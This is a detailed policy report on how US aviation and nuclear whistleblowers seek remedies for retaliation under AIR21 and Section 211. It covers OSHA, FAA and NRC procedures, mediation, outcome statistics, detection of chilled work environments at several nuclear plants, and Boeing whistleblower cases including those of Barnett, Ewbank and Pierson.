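Retaliation cases depend on why a manager fired someone, which documents rarely prove. In aviation, OSHA investigates the retaliation while the FAA investigates the safety violation, but in the nuclear industry the NRC can also investigate the retaliation.

### Filing a complaint under AIR21

Suppose an airline mechanic tells her supervisor that someone signed off a landing-gear inspection that never took place. On May 20, the airline tells her it is firing her. She has 90 days, until August 18, to complain to OSHA. The 90 days start when she learns of the decision, even if she keeps working until the end of the month.

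An aviation worker can file a retaliation complaint with OSHA orally or in writing, in any language, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026). In 2003, OSHA required written complaints because it had found oral ones difficult to process. OSHA also said that year that it might treat a complaint as on time if the worker had mistakenly filed it with the FAA within the 90-day deadline.

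AIR21 covers employees of airlines and manufacturers, and of their contractors and suppliers, but how far it applies abroad is less clear. A Labor Department judge decided that it did not protect a Chinese national whose employer, a Chinese subsidiary of a US company, fired him in China. He had raised concerns about how a subcontractor made parts that US airlines allegedly used. Some people who make parts for American aircraft may therefore have no protection under AIR21 if they report a defect.

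Before investigating, OSHA checks whether the complaint, together with anything the worker adds in an interview, alleges that

- she did something the law protects,
- the employer knew or suspected that she had done it,
- the employer took action against her that might discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up, such as firing, demotion or denial of overtime,
- the circumstances suggest that her protected activity contributed to that action.

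The law can protect a mechanic who turns out to be wrong about the landing gear, but she must actually believe that the airline broke a safety rule, and that belief must be reasonable for someone with her training and experience. Her report must be specific enough to investigate, though she does not need to know which regulation applies. The law can also protect an employee who refuses to work. In one case, it protected a pilot who would not fly an aircraft until the airline inspected it, because he reasonably believed it had passed through severe turbulence.

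AIR21 does not protect workers who deliberately break aviation safety law without direction from their employer. Similar laws have the same exception, and in 1999 a federal appeals court applied it under one of those laws to workers who had knowingly run dangerous experiments without their employer's approval. If the mechanic had signed the false inspection record herself because her supervisor told her to, she could still report it and keep her protection.

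### Proving the reason

The mechanic has to show that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it affected the airline's decision in any way, alone or with other factors. If the airline says it fired her for being late five times, she can accept that her lateness mattered and still win, as long as her report also contributed to the decision.

OSHA looks for evidence of retaliation, such as a short gap between the report and the firing, hostile remarks about the report, or an unconvincing explanation from the airline. It also compares how the airline treated the employee before and after the report, and how it treated other employees. OSHA can attribute knowledge of the report to the airline even if the manager who fired the employee didn't know about it, for example when a supervisor who did know pushed for the firing.

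If she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the airline can still win by proving that it would have fired her anyway. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than "probably true". Personnel records showing that the airline had fired every other mechanic with five late arrivals might be enough, but a manager's statement that he had been planning to fire her probably wouldn't be.

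These rules favor the worker with good reason, since the employer holds most of the evidence about its own decisions, and almost anyone who has worked somewhere for years has done something that could justify discipline. The drawback is that an employer may hesitate to fire a poor worker who has recently reported a safety problem.

### Remedies, hearing and appeal

If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the airline retaliated, it can order the airline to reinstate the mechanic, pay her lost wages, compensate her for other harm and cover her reasonable legal costs. It can also order relief such as a neutral reference. A worker who complains in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

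Either side can object to OSHA's findings and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Labor Department. An objection suspends every part of OSHA's order except reinstatement, so the airline may have to take the mechanic back while it contests the case.

| Stage | Who handles it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | OSHA | 90 days after the worker learns of the decision |
| Investigation | OSHA | 60 days |
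| Objection | Worker or employer | 30 days after the findings |
| Hearing | Administrative law judge | None, but the law says "expeditiously" |
| Final order | Labor Department | 120 days after the hearing ends |
| Appeal to a federal court | US court of appeals | 60 days after the final order |

The judge considers the case from the beginning. OSHA normally takes no part, and its investigation file does not automatically become evidence, so the mechanic has to present her own case against the airline's lawyers. She and the airline can demand documents from each other. The loser can ask the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board to take the case, and the Secretary of Labor can choose to review that board's decision before it goes to a federal court of appeals.

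A worker cannot take an AIR21 claim to a federal trial court, even if the Labor Department misses every deadline. Several other whistleblower laws let workers go to that court when the agency is slow.

### What the FAA and OSHA tell each other

OSHA and the FAA first agreed on how to share these cases in a memorandum of understanding that took effect in March 2002 (OSHA, 2002). They signed a new one in December 2015. Under the current memorandum (OSHA, 2015), the FAA must promptly send OSHA a copy of any retaliation complaint it receives, with the worker's contact details. It must also tell the worker that only the Labor Department can provide a personal remedy and that the filing deadline is 90 days. The FAA does not file the complaint for the worker, who should contact the Labor Department personally.

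When the FAA investigates the safety issue, it tells OSHA the general results, including whether it found a violation. OSHA sends the FAA its retaliation complaints and findings, and keeps it informed about later hearings and court cases. The National Law Review adds that the agencies exchange complaint totals every quarter and meet once a year to discuss how the arrangement is working.

These exchanges help most when a worker contacts only one agency. If the mechanic tells OSHA about her firing but doesn't report the landing gear to the FAA, the FAA still learns of the possible violation. If she tells only the FAA, she learns about a deadline she might otherwise miss.

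The memorandum does not require either agency to adopt the other's conclusion. The FAA might find that another mechanic had inspected the landing gear and the record was correct. OSHA could still find retaliation, because the mechanic who reported the record may have had good reason to believe it was false. The FAA's finding would hurt her case only if it showed that no reasonable mechanic could have made the same mistake. Conversely, the FAA might confirm that the record was false while OSHA accepts that the airline fired her for another reason. The confirmed violation would help her prove that her belief was reasonable, but it would not show why the airline fired her.

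The FAA can also fine an employer for retaliation that violates AIR21, according to The National Law Review, but the maximum was $1,000 when OSHA described this power in 2003. A fine of that size would hardly deter an airline, so the main deterrent was what the employer might have to pay the worker.

### John Barnett

John Barnett worked for Boeing for about three decades, and from 2010 he was a quality manager at its 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He said that workers left sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring, and that the factory lost track of defective parts and workers installed some of them in aircraft. He also said that about a quarter of the emergency oxygen systems in one set of tests did not work properly.

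The FAA confirmed some of his concerns. In 2017, it found that Boeing could not locate at least 53 parts that did not meet requirements and told the company to correct the problem. It also required Boeing to remove shavings from 787s before delivery. Boeing acknowledged that a supplier had sent it some faulty oxygen bottles but denied installing any of them.

Barnett filed an AIR21 complaint with OSHA in January 2017 and retired that year. He accused Boeing of disparaging him, holding back his career and pushing him into early retirement because of his reports. Boeing denied the accusations. AIR21 did not yet name manufacturers, so his claim depended on treating Boeing as a contractor to the airlines. OSHA did not find reasonable cause to believe that Boeing had retaliated. Barnett objected, which sent the case to an administrative law judge.

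Seven years after Barnett filed his complaint, the judge had still not held the hearing. In March 2024, he traveled to Charleston, where lawyers for both sides questioned him under oath. He died there on March 9, at age 62, before the questioning ended. The police concluded that he had taken his own life. In March 2025, his family sued Boeing in federal court for wrongful death, alleging that the company's treatment of him had caused the depression and post-traumatic stress that led to his death.

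The FAA's and OSHA's findings are compatible, but OSHA's was only preliminary because the judge would have considered the evidence afresh. Barnett died before that could happen. If the Labor Department had met AIR21's time limits, he would probably have had a final decision within a year or two. He could never have taken his AIR21 claim to a federal trial court, though his family could bring their wrongful-death claim in one.

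### Retaliation against nuclear workers

Nuclear workers have 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department under Section 211, twice as long as aviation workers have. As in aviation, OSHA investigates the complaint, and the worker has to show that protected activity contributed to the employer's decision.

| | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (Section 211) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file with OSHA | 90 days | 180 days |
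| If the Labor Department is slow | The worker has to wait | After a year without a final decision, the worker can sue in a federal trial court |
| Who can compensate the worker | Labor Department | Labor Department or the court |
| What the safety regulator can do about retaliation | The FAA can fine the employer, but OSHA investigates | The NRC can investigate and penalize the employer itself |

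The NRC's own rules also prohibit retaliation, so it can treat a retaliatory firing as a violation by the licensee, like a missed test or a false record. A worker who complains only to the NRC may get nothing even if the plant is fined, so NRC staff have to warn allegers that they must seek a personal remedy from the Labor Department.

The NRC and the Labor Department can investigate a firing at the same time. When the Allegation Review Board decides how urgently the NRC should investigate, it disregards whether the Labor Department is also investigating. If the Labor Department or a court finds that a licensee retaliated, the NRC may send the licensee a letter asking how it will limit the effect on other workers, though it sent none in 2024. If the case is already well known, the NRC can make the letter public to show workers that it is paying attention.

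The overlap between the agencies duplicates some work, but the NRC needs to know whether the remaining workers will report the next problem, even if the fired worker has already found a better job.

### Mediation before an investigation

The NRC's Allegation Review Board, with advice from an NRC lawyer, first decides whether the worker has alleged enough to suggest retaliation. The test has almost the same four parts as OSHA's. If the worker passes it, the NRC usually offers mediation before investigating, so that a neutral third party can help the worker and the employer look for a settlement. Exceptions should be rare, and the directive requires the director of the Office of Enforcement to approve them.

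What happens next depends on the response:

- If the two sides settle, NRC lawyers check the agreement for terms that would violate its rules, such as a ban on talking to the agency. If there are none, the NRC does not investigate the alleged retaliation or penalize the employer for it.
- If the worker declines mediation, the employer doesn't respond, or the talks fail, the board asks the Office of Investigations to investigate.
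- If the worker doesn't respond to the offer, the board considers closing the concern.

The NRC also accepts settlements that a worker and a licensee reach through the company's own mediation program. Mediation does not extend the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. A worker who waits for the outcome could lose the right to a personal remedy, so filing with the department first is safer.

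The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* argues that mediation can limit the damage to a workplace faster than an investigation, which may take up to a year. When a fired operator gets their job back within weeks, coworkers see evidence that raising concerns is safe. The worker also gives up little by trying mediation, because either side can leave at any time and the NRC can still investigate.

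The main argument against mediation is that when a case settles, the NRC never learns whether the manager retaliated, so it can't penalize that manager or warn the next plant that hires them. A company could also settle with each worker a manager punishes and treat the payments as a routine expense. Employers have the strongest incentive to settle when the evidence against them is good, so the cases most likely to lead to a penalty may be the ones that never reach investigators.

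The NRC still evaluates any separate safety concern that the worker raised, so a company cannot avoid the inspection of a valve by settling with the worker. For a single dispute between a worker and a supervisor, mediation is probably the better choice. Mediation is much harder to defend when several workers have accused the same manager. The NRC could keep a record of settlements at each site and investigate when a manager's name recurs, even if every worker was satisfied.

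### The NRC's retaliation cases in 2024

In 2024, 41% of the discrimination concerns the NRC received about reactors met the initial test, up from 39% in 2023. As of April 30, 2025, the agency had substantiated none of the 2024 concerns, but most of those that warranted investigation were still with investigators or in mediation.

The NRC had closed 26% of the concerns that met the test. In 83% of those, the worker had been eligible for mediation or an investigation but withdrew before the agency reached a conclusion. So workers had already dropped roughly one in five plausible retaliation claims.

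The published figures do not show why people withdrew. Some may have found other work, or decided to rely on the Labor Department, which, unlike the NRC, can award them money. Others may have been unwilling to let the NRC give their names to the employer, which it always does in a retaliation investigation. If many withdrew out of fear, the withdrawals would be evidence of a problem. The NRC could find out by asking them.

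At its 2024 rate, mediation resolves few disputes and keeps few cases away from investigators. The NRC offered mediation 18 times that year, and eight offers led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025, one of those eight cases had settled, two were still open, and the other five had apparently ended without a settlement. The settled case came from an allegation made before 2024. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

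The St. Lucie plant in Florida shows how hard it is to prove retaliation against an individual. The NRC received six discrimination concerns from employees there in 2024, half of them involving the operations department. It closed all six without substantiating any, and a third of the workers had chosen not to pursue theirs. But NRC inspectors concluded that senior managers had created a chilled work environment in that same department. Both findings can be right, since workers may fear managers who did not unlawfully punish any of the six. A regulator that looked only at individual retaliation claims would have missed the chilled work environment.

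### How OSHA's cases end

OSHA's latest published breakdown by law covers fiscal 2018 to 2023. The table adds up the six years.

| Outcome | AIR21 | Section 211 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) |
| Moved to federal court | 0 | 6 (4%) |
| Total | 484 | 159 |

In fiscal 2023, OSHA decided 66 AIR21 complaints. It found retaliation in two, dismissed 43 and recorded nine settlements. Workers withdrew the other 12.

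Findings of retaliation are rare under both laws, but workers also get something through settlements. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the worker, which raises the success rate to 19% under AIR21 and 28% under Section 211. Settlements also help explain why findings are rare, because an employer that expects to lose has a good reason to settle first. The totals don't show how much anyone received, so a settlement could be a return to work with full back pay or a small sum that a worker accepted out of exhaustion.

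A case can also continue after OSHA dismisses it. The table still counts a case as dismissed if the worker later won before a judge or was still waiting for a hearing. The six nuclear cases that moved to federal court suggest that few workers use that option, although the figures probably miss workers who moved their cases there after OSHA had finished its part.

OSHA's new Section 211 cases fell from 31 in fiscal 2018 to 13 in fiscal 2023, and its new AIR21 cases fell from 88 to 64. Retaliation may have become less common, or workers may have become less willing to complain or less aware that they could. NRC investigators opened 19 retaliation cases in fiscal 2024, more than the 13 OSHA opened under Section 211 the year before, so some nuclear workers probably go to the NRC without seeking a personal remedy.

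### How long the cases take

OSHA's fiscal 2027 budget request gives only a combined figure for the age of cases under the 25 whistleblower laws it enforces. At the end of fiscal 2025, open investigations had been pending for an average of 151 days. The document gives the average a year earlier as 184 days on one page and 187 on another. OSHA attributes the drop to special teams it assigned to the oldest cases.

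That is a real improvement, but 151 days is still two and a half times what AIR21 allows for an investigation. The figure measures how long open cases have waited so far, not how long a worker waits for an answer, and it falls as soon as OSHA closes a few very old cases. It also excludes time spent before a judge, which made up a large part of Barnett's case.

OSHA's whistleblower program, which investigates retaliation complaints, shrank from the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025. It completed 3,245 investigations in fiscal 2025 and planned to complete 2,574 in fiscal 2026. Since it took on 3,352 new cases in 2025, the number of open cases would grow quickly unless far fewer workers complained.

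The budget request also proposes that OSHA keep only the retaliation cases that arise under its own workplace safety law. A new Office of Civil Rights would take over cases under the other 24 laws, including AIR21 and Section 211. OSHA argues that these cases, about 30% of the complaints it receives, have slowed its main work. Aviation and nuclear workers might benefit from an office that does not treat their cases as a distraction. But its investigators would have to learn to judge whether a mechanic's or reactor operator's safety concern was reasonable, and the FAA would need a new agreement about which complaints and findings to share.

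## Detecting workplaces where people have stopped reporting

Individual retaliation claims can fail even at a plant where people are afraid, as they did at St. Lucie in 2024, so the NRC also looks at allegations in aggregate. When many workers at one plant take their concerns to the government, they may have stopped trusting their managers, and some of their coworkers may have stopped reporting problems.

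The NRC wants every plant to have a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees can raise safety concerns with management and the agency without fear of retaliation. A plant where employees are afraid to do so has a chilled work environment.

### Finding the outliers

Each year, NRC staff review five years of allegations about each reactor site. They concentrate on allegations from current or former employees of the licensee or its contractors, and from anonymous reporters. Complaints from the public and official reports from managers are weak evidence of whether workers are afraid.

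Staff then compare each site's total for the year with the median, the figure for the middle site. Sites with more workers usually produce more allegations, so the NRC sets a higher threshold for them:

| Site | Staff look closer if the total exceeds | With the 2024 median of three |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 times the median | 7 or more |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 times the median | 10 or more |
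| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 times the median | 14 or more |

Staff can use national figures to distinguish a problem at one plant from a change across the industry. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023*, workers raised 56 concerns about chilling effects at reactors that year. They most often blamed managers for asking why they had written a condition report (an entry in the corrective action program), telling them to talk to management before writing one or calling the NRC, or putting them under schedule pressure. In 2024 the number of concerns fell by 40%, to about 34, and ten of those came from St. Lucie.

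Six sites crossed the thresholds in 2023 and 2024. Three of them (Columbia, River Bend and St. Lucie) had a chilled group of workers, and the NRC judged the environment at the other three (Watts Bar, Turkey Point and Quad Cities) to be healthy or adequate. That is a good yield for a method that only counts allegations, but we don't know whether chilled groups are less common at plants with ordinary numbers of allegations.

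A high total of allegations to the NRC may mean that workers distrust the plant's internal channels, that the plant has many problems, or that workers know about the NRC and are comfortable calling it. A low total may mean that managers are fixing what people report to them, or that people are too afraid to tell anyone.

### What the NRC can do

Since no regulation requires a safety-conscious work environment, the NRC mostly relies on questions and pressure. Its inspectors interview workers, alone or in groups, and ask whether they would report a problem and to whom.

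The NRC can also ask the licensee to investigate. In 2023 it sent Turkey Point, a Florida plant, a request for information about an alleged chilled environment in the radiation protection department. The plant ran an anonymous survey and interviewed 97% of the department. NRC inspectors then held their own interviews and concluded that the environment was healthy. Although the company was asking its own workers whether they feared it, the anonymous survey and the NRC's interviews made the answer much more credible than Exelon's nine interviews with guards at Peach Bottom.

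If the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correction, it typically sends the licensee a chilling effect letter asking for a plan. It sent none in 2024, even though it found a chilled department at St. Lucie that year. A confirmatory order is stronger because it legally binds the licensee to corrections it has agreed to make.

### St. Lucie and Quad Cities

Onsite allegations about St. Lucie rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Three-quarters came from the licensee's employees, and most of the concerns about chilling effects involved the operations department, which runs the reactors.

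NRC inspectors missed the problem during a routine inspection that ended in June 2024. They interviewed 12 people in engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that these workers felt free to raise concerns. But most of the 12 were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the plant's employee concerns program, an internal channel for workers who don't want to go through their supervisors.

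A specialist in safety culture then led a separate evaluation of the operations department, which included interviews with about 75 people. The team found that senior managers' behavior had discouraged staff in the department from speaking up, and that most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The two results are compatible because the first team did not interview anyone in operations.

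The plant took corrective actions, which NRC inspectors reviewed in December 2024. The inspectors returned in March 2025, examined two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture, and spoke with 29 people, mostly from operations. They found no new problems.

The allegation count at Quad Cities looked similar, rising from three onsite allegations to 11. But inspectors interviewed 179 people there in late 2024 and judged the work environment adequate. They also found that the plant had dealt with the findings of a 2023 inspection of that environment.

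The plants' internal channels help explain the difference. At Quad Cities, the employee concerns program also received more nuclear safety concerns in 2024, so workers were still reporting problems internally. At St. Lucie, the NRC received six retaliation claims while the licensee observed none. One would expect this gap if workers did not trust the company to handle their complaints.

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* shows what happened next:

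| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Watts Bar | 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Palisades | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The drop in reports to the NRC from St. Lucie probably means that operators have regained confidence in their managers, because the 2025 interviews also point that way. Without the interviews, we couldn't tell whether that had happened or operators had given up on the NRC as well as their managers.

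Since 2022, the NRC has also substantiated nine allegations at St. Lucie and responded to them with regulatory action, compared with one at Quad Cities, according to its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*. Over that period, St. Lucie had 35 allegations from all sources and Quad Cities had 19, and a few are still open.

The increase at Palisades in 2025 may have been an early sign of the fear the NRC found there in 2026, but preparations for the restart also gave workers more to complain about.

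### The Watts Bar letter

In late 2015, allegations and its own inspections led the NRC to review the operations department at TVA's Watts Bar plant. Workers also used other channels. TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017) says that TVA's inspector general received a hotline complaint on January 4, 2016, about a chilled and hostile environment in the same department, and later shared information with the NRC. Someone also contacted the plant's employee concerns program that month.

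On March 23, 2016, the NRC sent its chilling effect letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*. It wrote that operators feared retaliation and that people outside the control room had exerted undue influence over them. The NRC had not identified any serious safety violations at that point. It added that managers had received warnings through internal channels but had not fully acted on them.

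TVA had 30 days to send a plan that covered

- what it would do immediately to keep performance acceptable,
- how people independent of the department would assess the problem,
- how well a 2009 order about earlier problems of this kind was working,
- whether other departments were affected,
- what it would correct and how it would measure the results,
- what it would do about the past performance of its internal reporting channels.

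The NRC also made the letter public and asked TVA to tell the workforce about it promptly. Operators could therefore see that the agency had taken their side on at least one point.

In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), TVA agreed that some operators were afraid to raise concerns. It had already replaced the site vice president, who moved to planning work, and appointed a temporary executive to improve communication between employees and managers. It had also told staff that the control room had the final say over plant operations. The team that assessed the problem included a retired NRC regional administrator.

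Later that year, NRC inspectors found that TVA had not properly carried out the 2009 order, which required it to review firings and other punishments before they took effect. Reviewers had to ask whether the action was lawful and whether coworkers might see it as retaliation even if it was legitimate. The failure lasted from November 2014 to August 2016, including the five months after the letter. In July 2017, the NRC issued a second order with a long list of corrections. It also covered TVA's two other nuclear plants and its corporate offices, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Order Outlines TVA Corrective Actions* (2017).

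TVA's inspector general doubted that the company had looked high enough in its own management for the cause. None of the 51 actions TVA had identified concerned upper management, and the inspector general suggested that this might help explain why chilled workplaces had kept recurring at TVA for a decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* quotes this criticism approvingly. The criticism is fair, because training supervisors does little good if the pressure comes from the people above them.

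TVA told the NRC in October 2019 that it had met the criteria for closing the letter. In March 2020, four years after sending the letter, the NRC said TVA had made progress toward meeting those criteria.

The NRC also found a way to enforce part of what it could not require directly. TVA's own operating procedure told operators to stop when unsure and not to let production override safety. A regulation requires plants to follow such procedures, so the NRC cited TVA for breaking this one during the November 2015 restart. TVA objected that the passage described general principles, and that the Commission had never meant its policy on safety culture to be enforceable. The NRC issued the violation anyway, without a fine for that part of the case. (The fine it proposed in 2020 was for other violations, including false information.)

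The problem later appeared in the plant's chemistry department, where NRC inspectors identified concerns about the work environment in 2022. In 2023, they found that TVA's corrections there seemed to have worked, and the 30 people they interviewed from several disciplines said they felt free to raise concerns. Both orders and the letter probably helped, but the 2009 order shows that a binding requirement can fail for almost two years if nobody checks that the company is following it.

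### How much a count can prove

Because the median is only three allegations, a few phone calls can make a site an outlier. If every site averaged three independent allegations a year, a one-reactor site would have about a 1 in 30 chance of getting seven or more in a given year. The US has nearly 20 such sites, so the NRC would flag one by chance about every two years. A two-reactor site would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of getting ten or more, so luck is a poor explanation for the increases at Quad Cities and especially St. Lucie.

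But allegations are not fully independent. The NRC counts allegations rather than people, so one determined worker can account for several. A single mistake can also lead to many allegations. At River Bend in 2023, most of the five concerns about site access were about the licensee's failure to end access for a small group of workers who had moved to another contractor. The NRC knows who most allegers are and could publish how many people are behind each site's total, at least for large sites where this would not expose anyone.

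The totals also change as the agency updates its records. In January 2026, the NRC listed four onsite allegations at Quad Cities for 2025, but by June it listed three. The count for Sequoyah, a TVA plant, was seven in the NRC's November 2025 table and later fell to five.

Changes in the workforce and publicity can have much larger effects. The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, had 38 onsite allegations in 2021, during construction, and only five in 2023, as construction was ending. The surge in whistleblower reports about Boeing in early 2024 followed an accident and a campaign to tell workers where to report. A chilling effect letter could also prompt more reports, because the licensee has to announce it to the workforce. More allegations in the following months could be a sign that the letter is working.

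The NRC's assumption that anonymous reports come from onsite workers did not determine whether St. Lucie or Quad Cities crossed the threshold, since both would have done so without those reports. Only about 4% of St. Lucie's allegations in 2024 were anonymous, as was one of the 11 at Quad Cities. An activist or a competitor could make an anonymous report, but the assumption is sensible because the workers most afraid of retaliation have the best reason to withhold their names.

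### Quiet plants

The thresholds can flag only plants with high totals. If everyone at a plant became too afraid to call the NRC, its total would fall to zero and the method would not flag the plant.

The NRC also appears to leave sites with no onsite allegations out of the median. The site totals in its 2024 report have a median of three without those sites and two with them. Based on number of reactors alone, a median of two would have added Columbia, Davis-Besse, Harris and Sequoyah to that year's reviews.

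Finding out whether a plant with few reports is healthy requires talking to the people who work there. The NRC did this routinely in its team inspections of how plants find and fix problems. At Watts Bar, for example, inspectors reviewed the corrective action program, the use of lessons from other plants, the plant's audits of itself, and whether workers felt free to raise concerns (NRC, 2017). These inspections now cover only the corrective action program. Unless the NRC asks workers about fear of retaliation in another routine inspection, it will rely more on allegations to identify plants where workers are afraid to make them.

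## How Boeing whistleblower allegations moved through the system, 2019 to 2024

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and 39% believed they had experienced "undue influence", the kind of warning that the NRC looks for at nuclear plants. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) places the survey at the height of work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within two years of entering service. Before the crashes, several insiders had raised concerns with Boeing's managers about the aircraft or the factory that built it. Others came forward afterward, and by 2024 employees were taking new allegations about three Boeing models to federal agencies and the Senate.

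### The crashes and the software

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a nearly new 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

The MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, MCAS received false readings and pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly.

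Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer-based course, without flight simulator training. Any feature that made the two aircraft seem different put this goal at risk. The goal is central to both the main engineering complaint and the criminal case.

### Curtis Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, worked on how cockpits alert pilots to failures. During the MAX's development, he wanted Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data when the normal instruments fail. The 787 already had a version. Managers rejected the idea twice because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training, and the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, rejected it a third time, according to Ewbank's complaint as reported in The Daily Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737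 Max* and the paper's earlier coverage.

Ewbank left Boeing in 2015 in protest at the design of the MAX, but later returned. After the Lion Air crash, he began writing down what he remembered. On April 29, 2019, seven weeks after the second MAX crash, he submitted his account to Boeing's internal investigators as an ethics complaint.

Ewbank also accused Boeing of withholding information from the European Union's aviation safety agency. The agency knew of five cases in which a 737's autothrottle, which controls engine power, disconnected during an approach and the crew did not respond properly, and it had asked Boeing whether there were more. In 2014, Ewbank and a colleague found another five that might be relevant, but he says his managers decided not to mention them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) quotes him conceding that this "may not be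 completely unethical", but he thought it showed how Boeing treated regulators.

The complaint reached the government through Boeing, which had sent it to the Justice Department by October 2019, according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019). The FBI interviewed Ewbank, who also gave his account to House investigators and, in June 2020, to the Senate Commerce Committee. Boeing would not confirm in 2019 that the complaint existed, so outsiders could not tell what its own investigators had concluded about it.

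Documents that Boeing gave the House committee support much of what Ewbank said. In a February 2013 email, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard on the MAX would probably jeopardize the plan to avoid simulator training. A March 2014 Boeing engineering document recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the 737 at the next suitable software update. It noted that the 737, unlike every other Boeing model, had no way to replace false air data on a pilot's display with correct data. The committee could therefore establish from Boeing's own records, without relying on Ewbank's memory, that engineers had wanted the system and that training had counted against it.

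It is less clear that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. Ewbank was not sure, according to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*. The House committee thought the system might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian pilots correctly diagnosed the problem and still crashed. Ewbank's stronger argument is that the checks behind synthetic airspeed can detect false angle-of-attack data and stop other systems from using it. If Boeing had applied such a check to MCAS, the software might not have activated on either flight.

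### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, complained about how workers were assembling the aircraft, not about its design. In early 2018, late deliveries of parts had disrupted the production line. According to *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019), the number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times its normal level, and quality problems increased by over 30%. Boeing still raised production from 47 aircraft a month to 52.

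Pierson asked Boeing to stop the line until workers could catch up. He spent nine months taking his concerns to increasingly senior people at the company before he turned to the government:

| Date | Whom he told | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2018 | The head of the 737 program, by email | Assured him that safety and quality came before schedule |
| July 18, 2018 | The same executive, in person | Refused to stop the line but promised an analysis of quality risks |
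| December 19, 2018 | Boeing's chief executive | Boeing's general counsel called him on January 7 |
| January and February 2019 | Boeing's lawyers | Wrote on February 14 that Boeing's data suggested no hidden safety problems |
| February 19, 2019 | Boeing's board | None before the second crash on March 10 |
| From March 12, 2019 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents | Interviewed him on June 26 about the Ethiopian crash, then wrote in August that his concerns were outside its role |
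| September 17, 2019 | The FAA and the Transportation Department | The FAA treated his letter as a hotline report, and the department did not reply |

Pierson retired in August 2018, before the first crash. When he testified to the House committee on December 11, 2019, the FAA still had not interviewed him, 12 weeks after his letter to the agency. The FAA now normally expects investigators to finish a hotline case in less time than that. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson promised at the hearing to investigate, according to *Following Whistleblower Testimony, FAA Administrator Vows to Investigate Boeing* (2019), an account by Pierson's law firm, Constantine Cannon.

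Pierson's emails are good evidence of what he told Boeing and when. He also wrote to the head of the 737 program the day after their meeting and recorded the promise to look for quality risks. The best-known remark from that meeting, "the military isn't a profit-making organization", comes from Pierson's account.

Pierson's evidence that factory conditions contributed to the crashes is weaker. Boeing called the suggestion "completely unfounded", according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. Pierson asked why angle-of-attack sensors had failed on two nearly new aircraft. But mechanics had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's faulty sensor shortly before its last flight with one from a repair shop, not the Renton production line. Problems at Renton could explain why the first sensor failed, but not the false readings on the flight that crashed.

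Pierson found 13 other safety incidents involving new MAXs. Together with the two crashes, they affected about 4% of the aircraft Boeing had delivered. To know whether that was unusual, one would have to compare it with the early record of other airliners, or of 737s that left Renton before the disruption.

### The Senate report of December 2021

Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee interviewed seven insiders who agreed to be named. Ewbank, Pierson and Martin Bickeboeller had worked for Boeing, three others were current or former FAA engineers, and one came from the engine maker GE Aviation. Most of the staff's report consists of the insiders' accounts, but the staff also had documents and, in a few cases, the FAA's findings.

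**Bickeboeller** was a senior Boeing engineer whose job included making sure that the 787's suppliers followed the rules for controlling its design. In 2008, he found that Mitsubishi's parts list for building the wings did not match Boeing's engineering list. He filed internal complaints in 2009, and Boeing removed him from the 787 program before the FAA approved production in August 2011. He considers his removal retaliation.

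In 2014, Bickeboeller complained to the FAA about another 787 supplier, Alenia Aermacchi. The agency confirmed his allegations and issued Boeing a plan to correct the problems. In October 2021, he complained to the FAA again, accusing Boeing of repeat violations. If he is right, the FAA correctly identified the earlier problems but did not make sure that Boeing fixed their cause.

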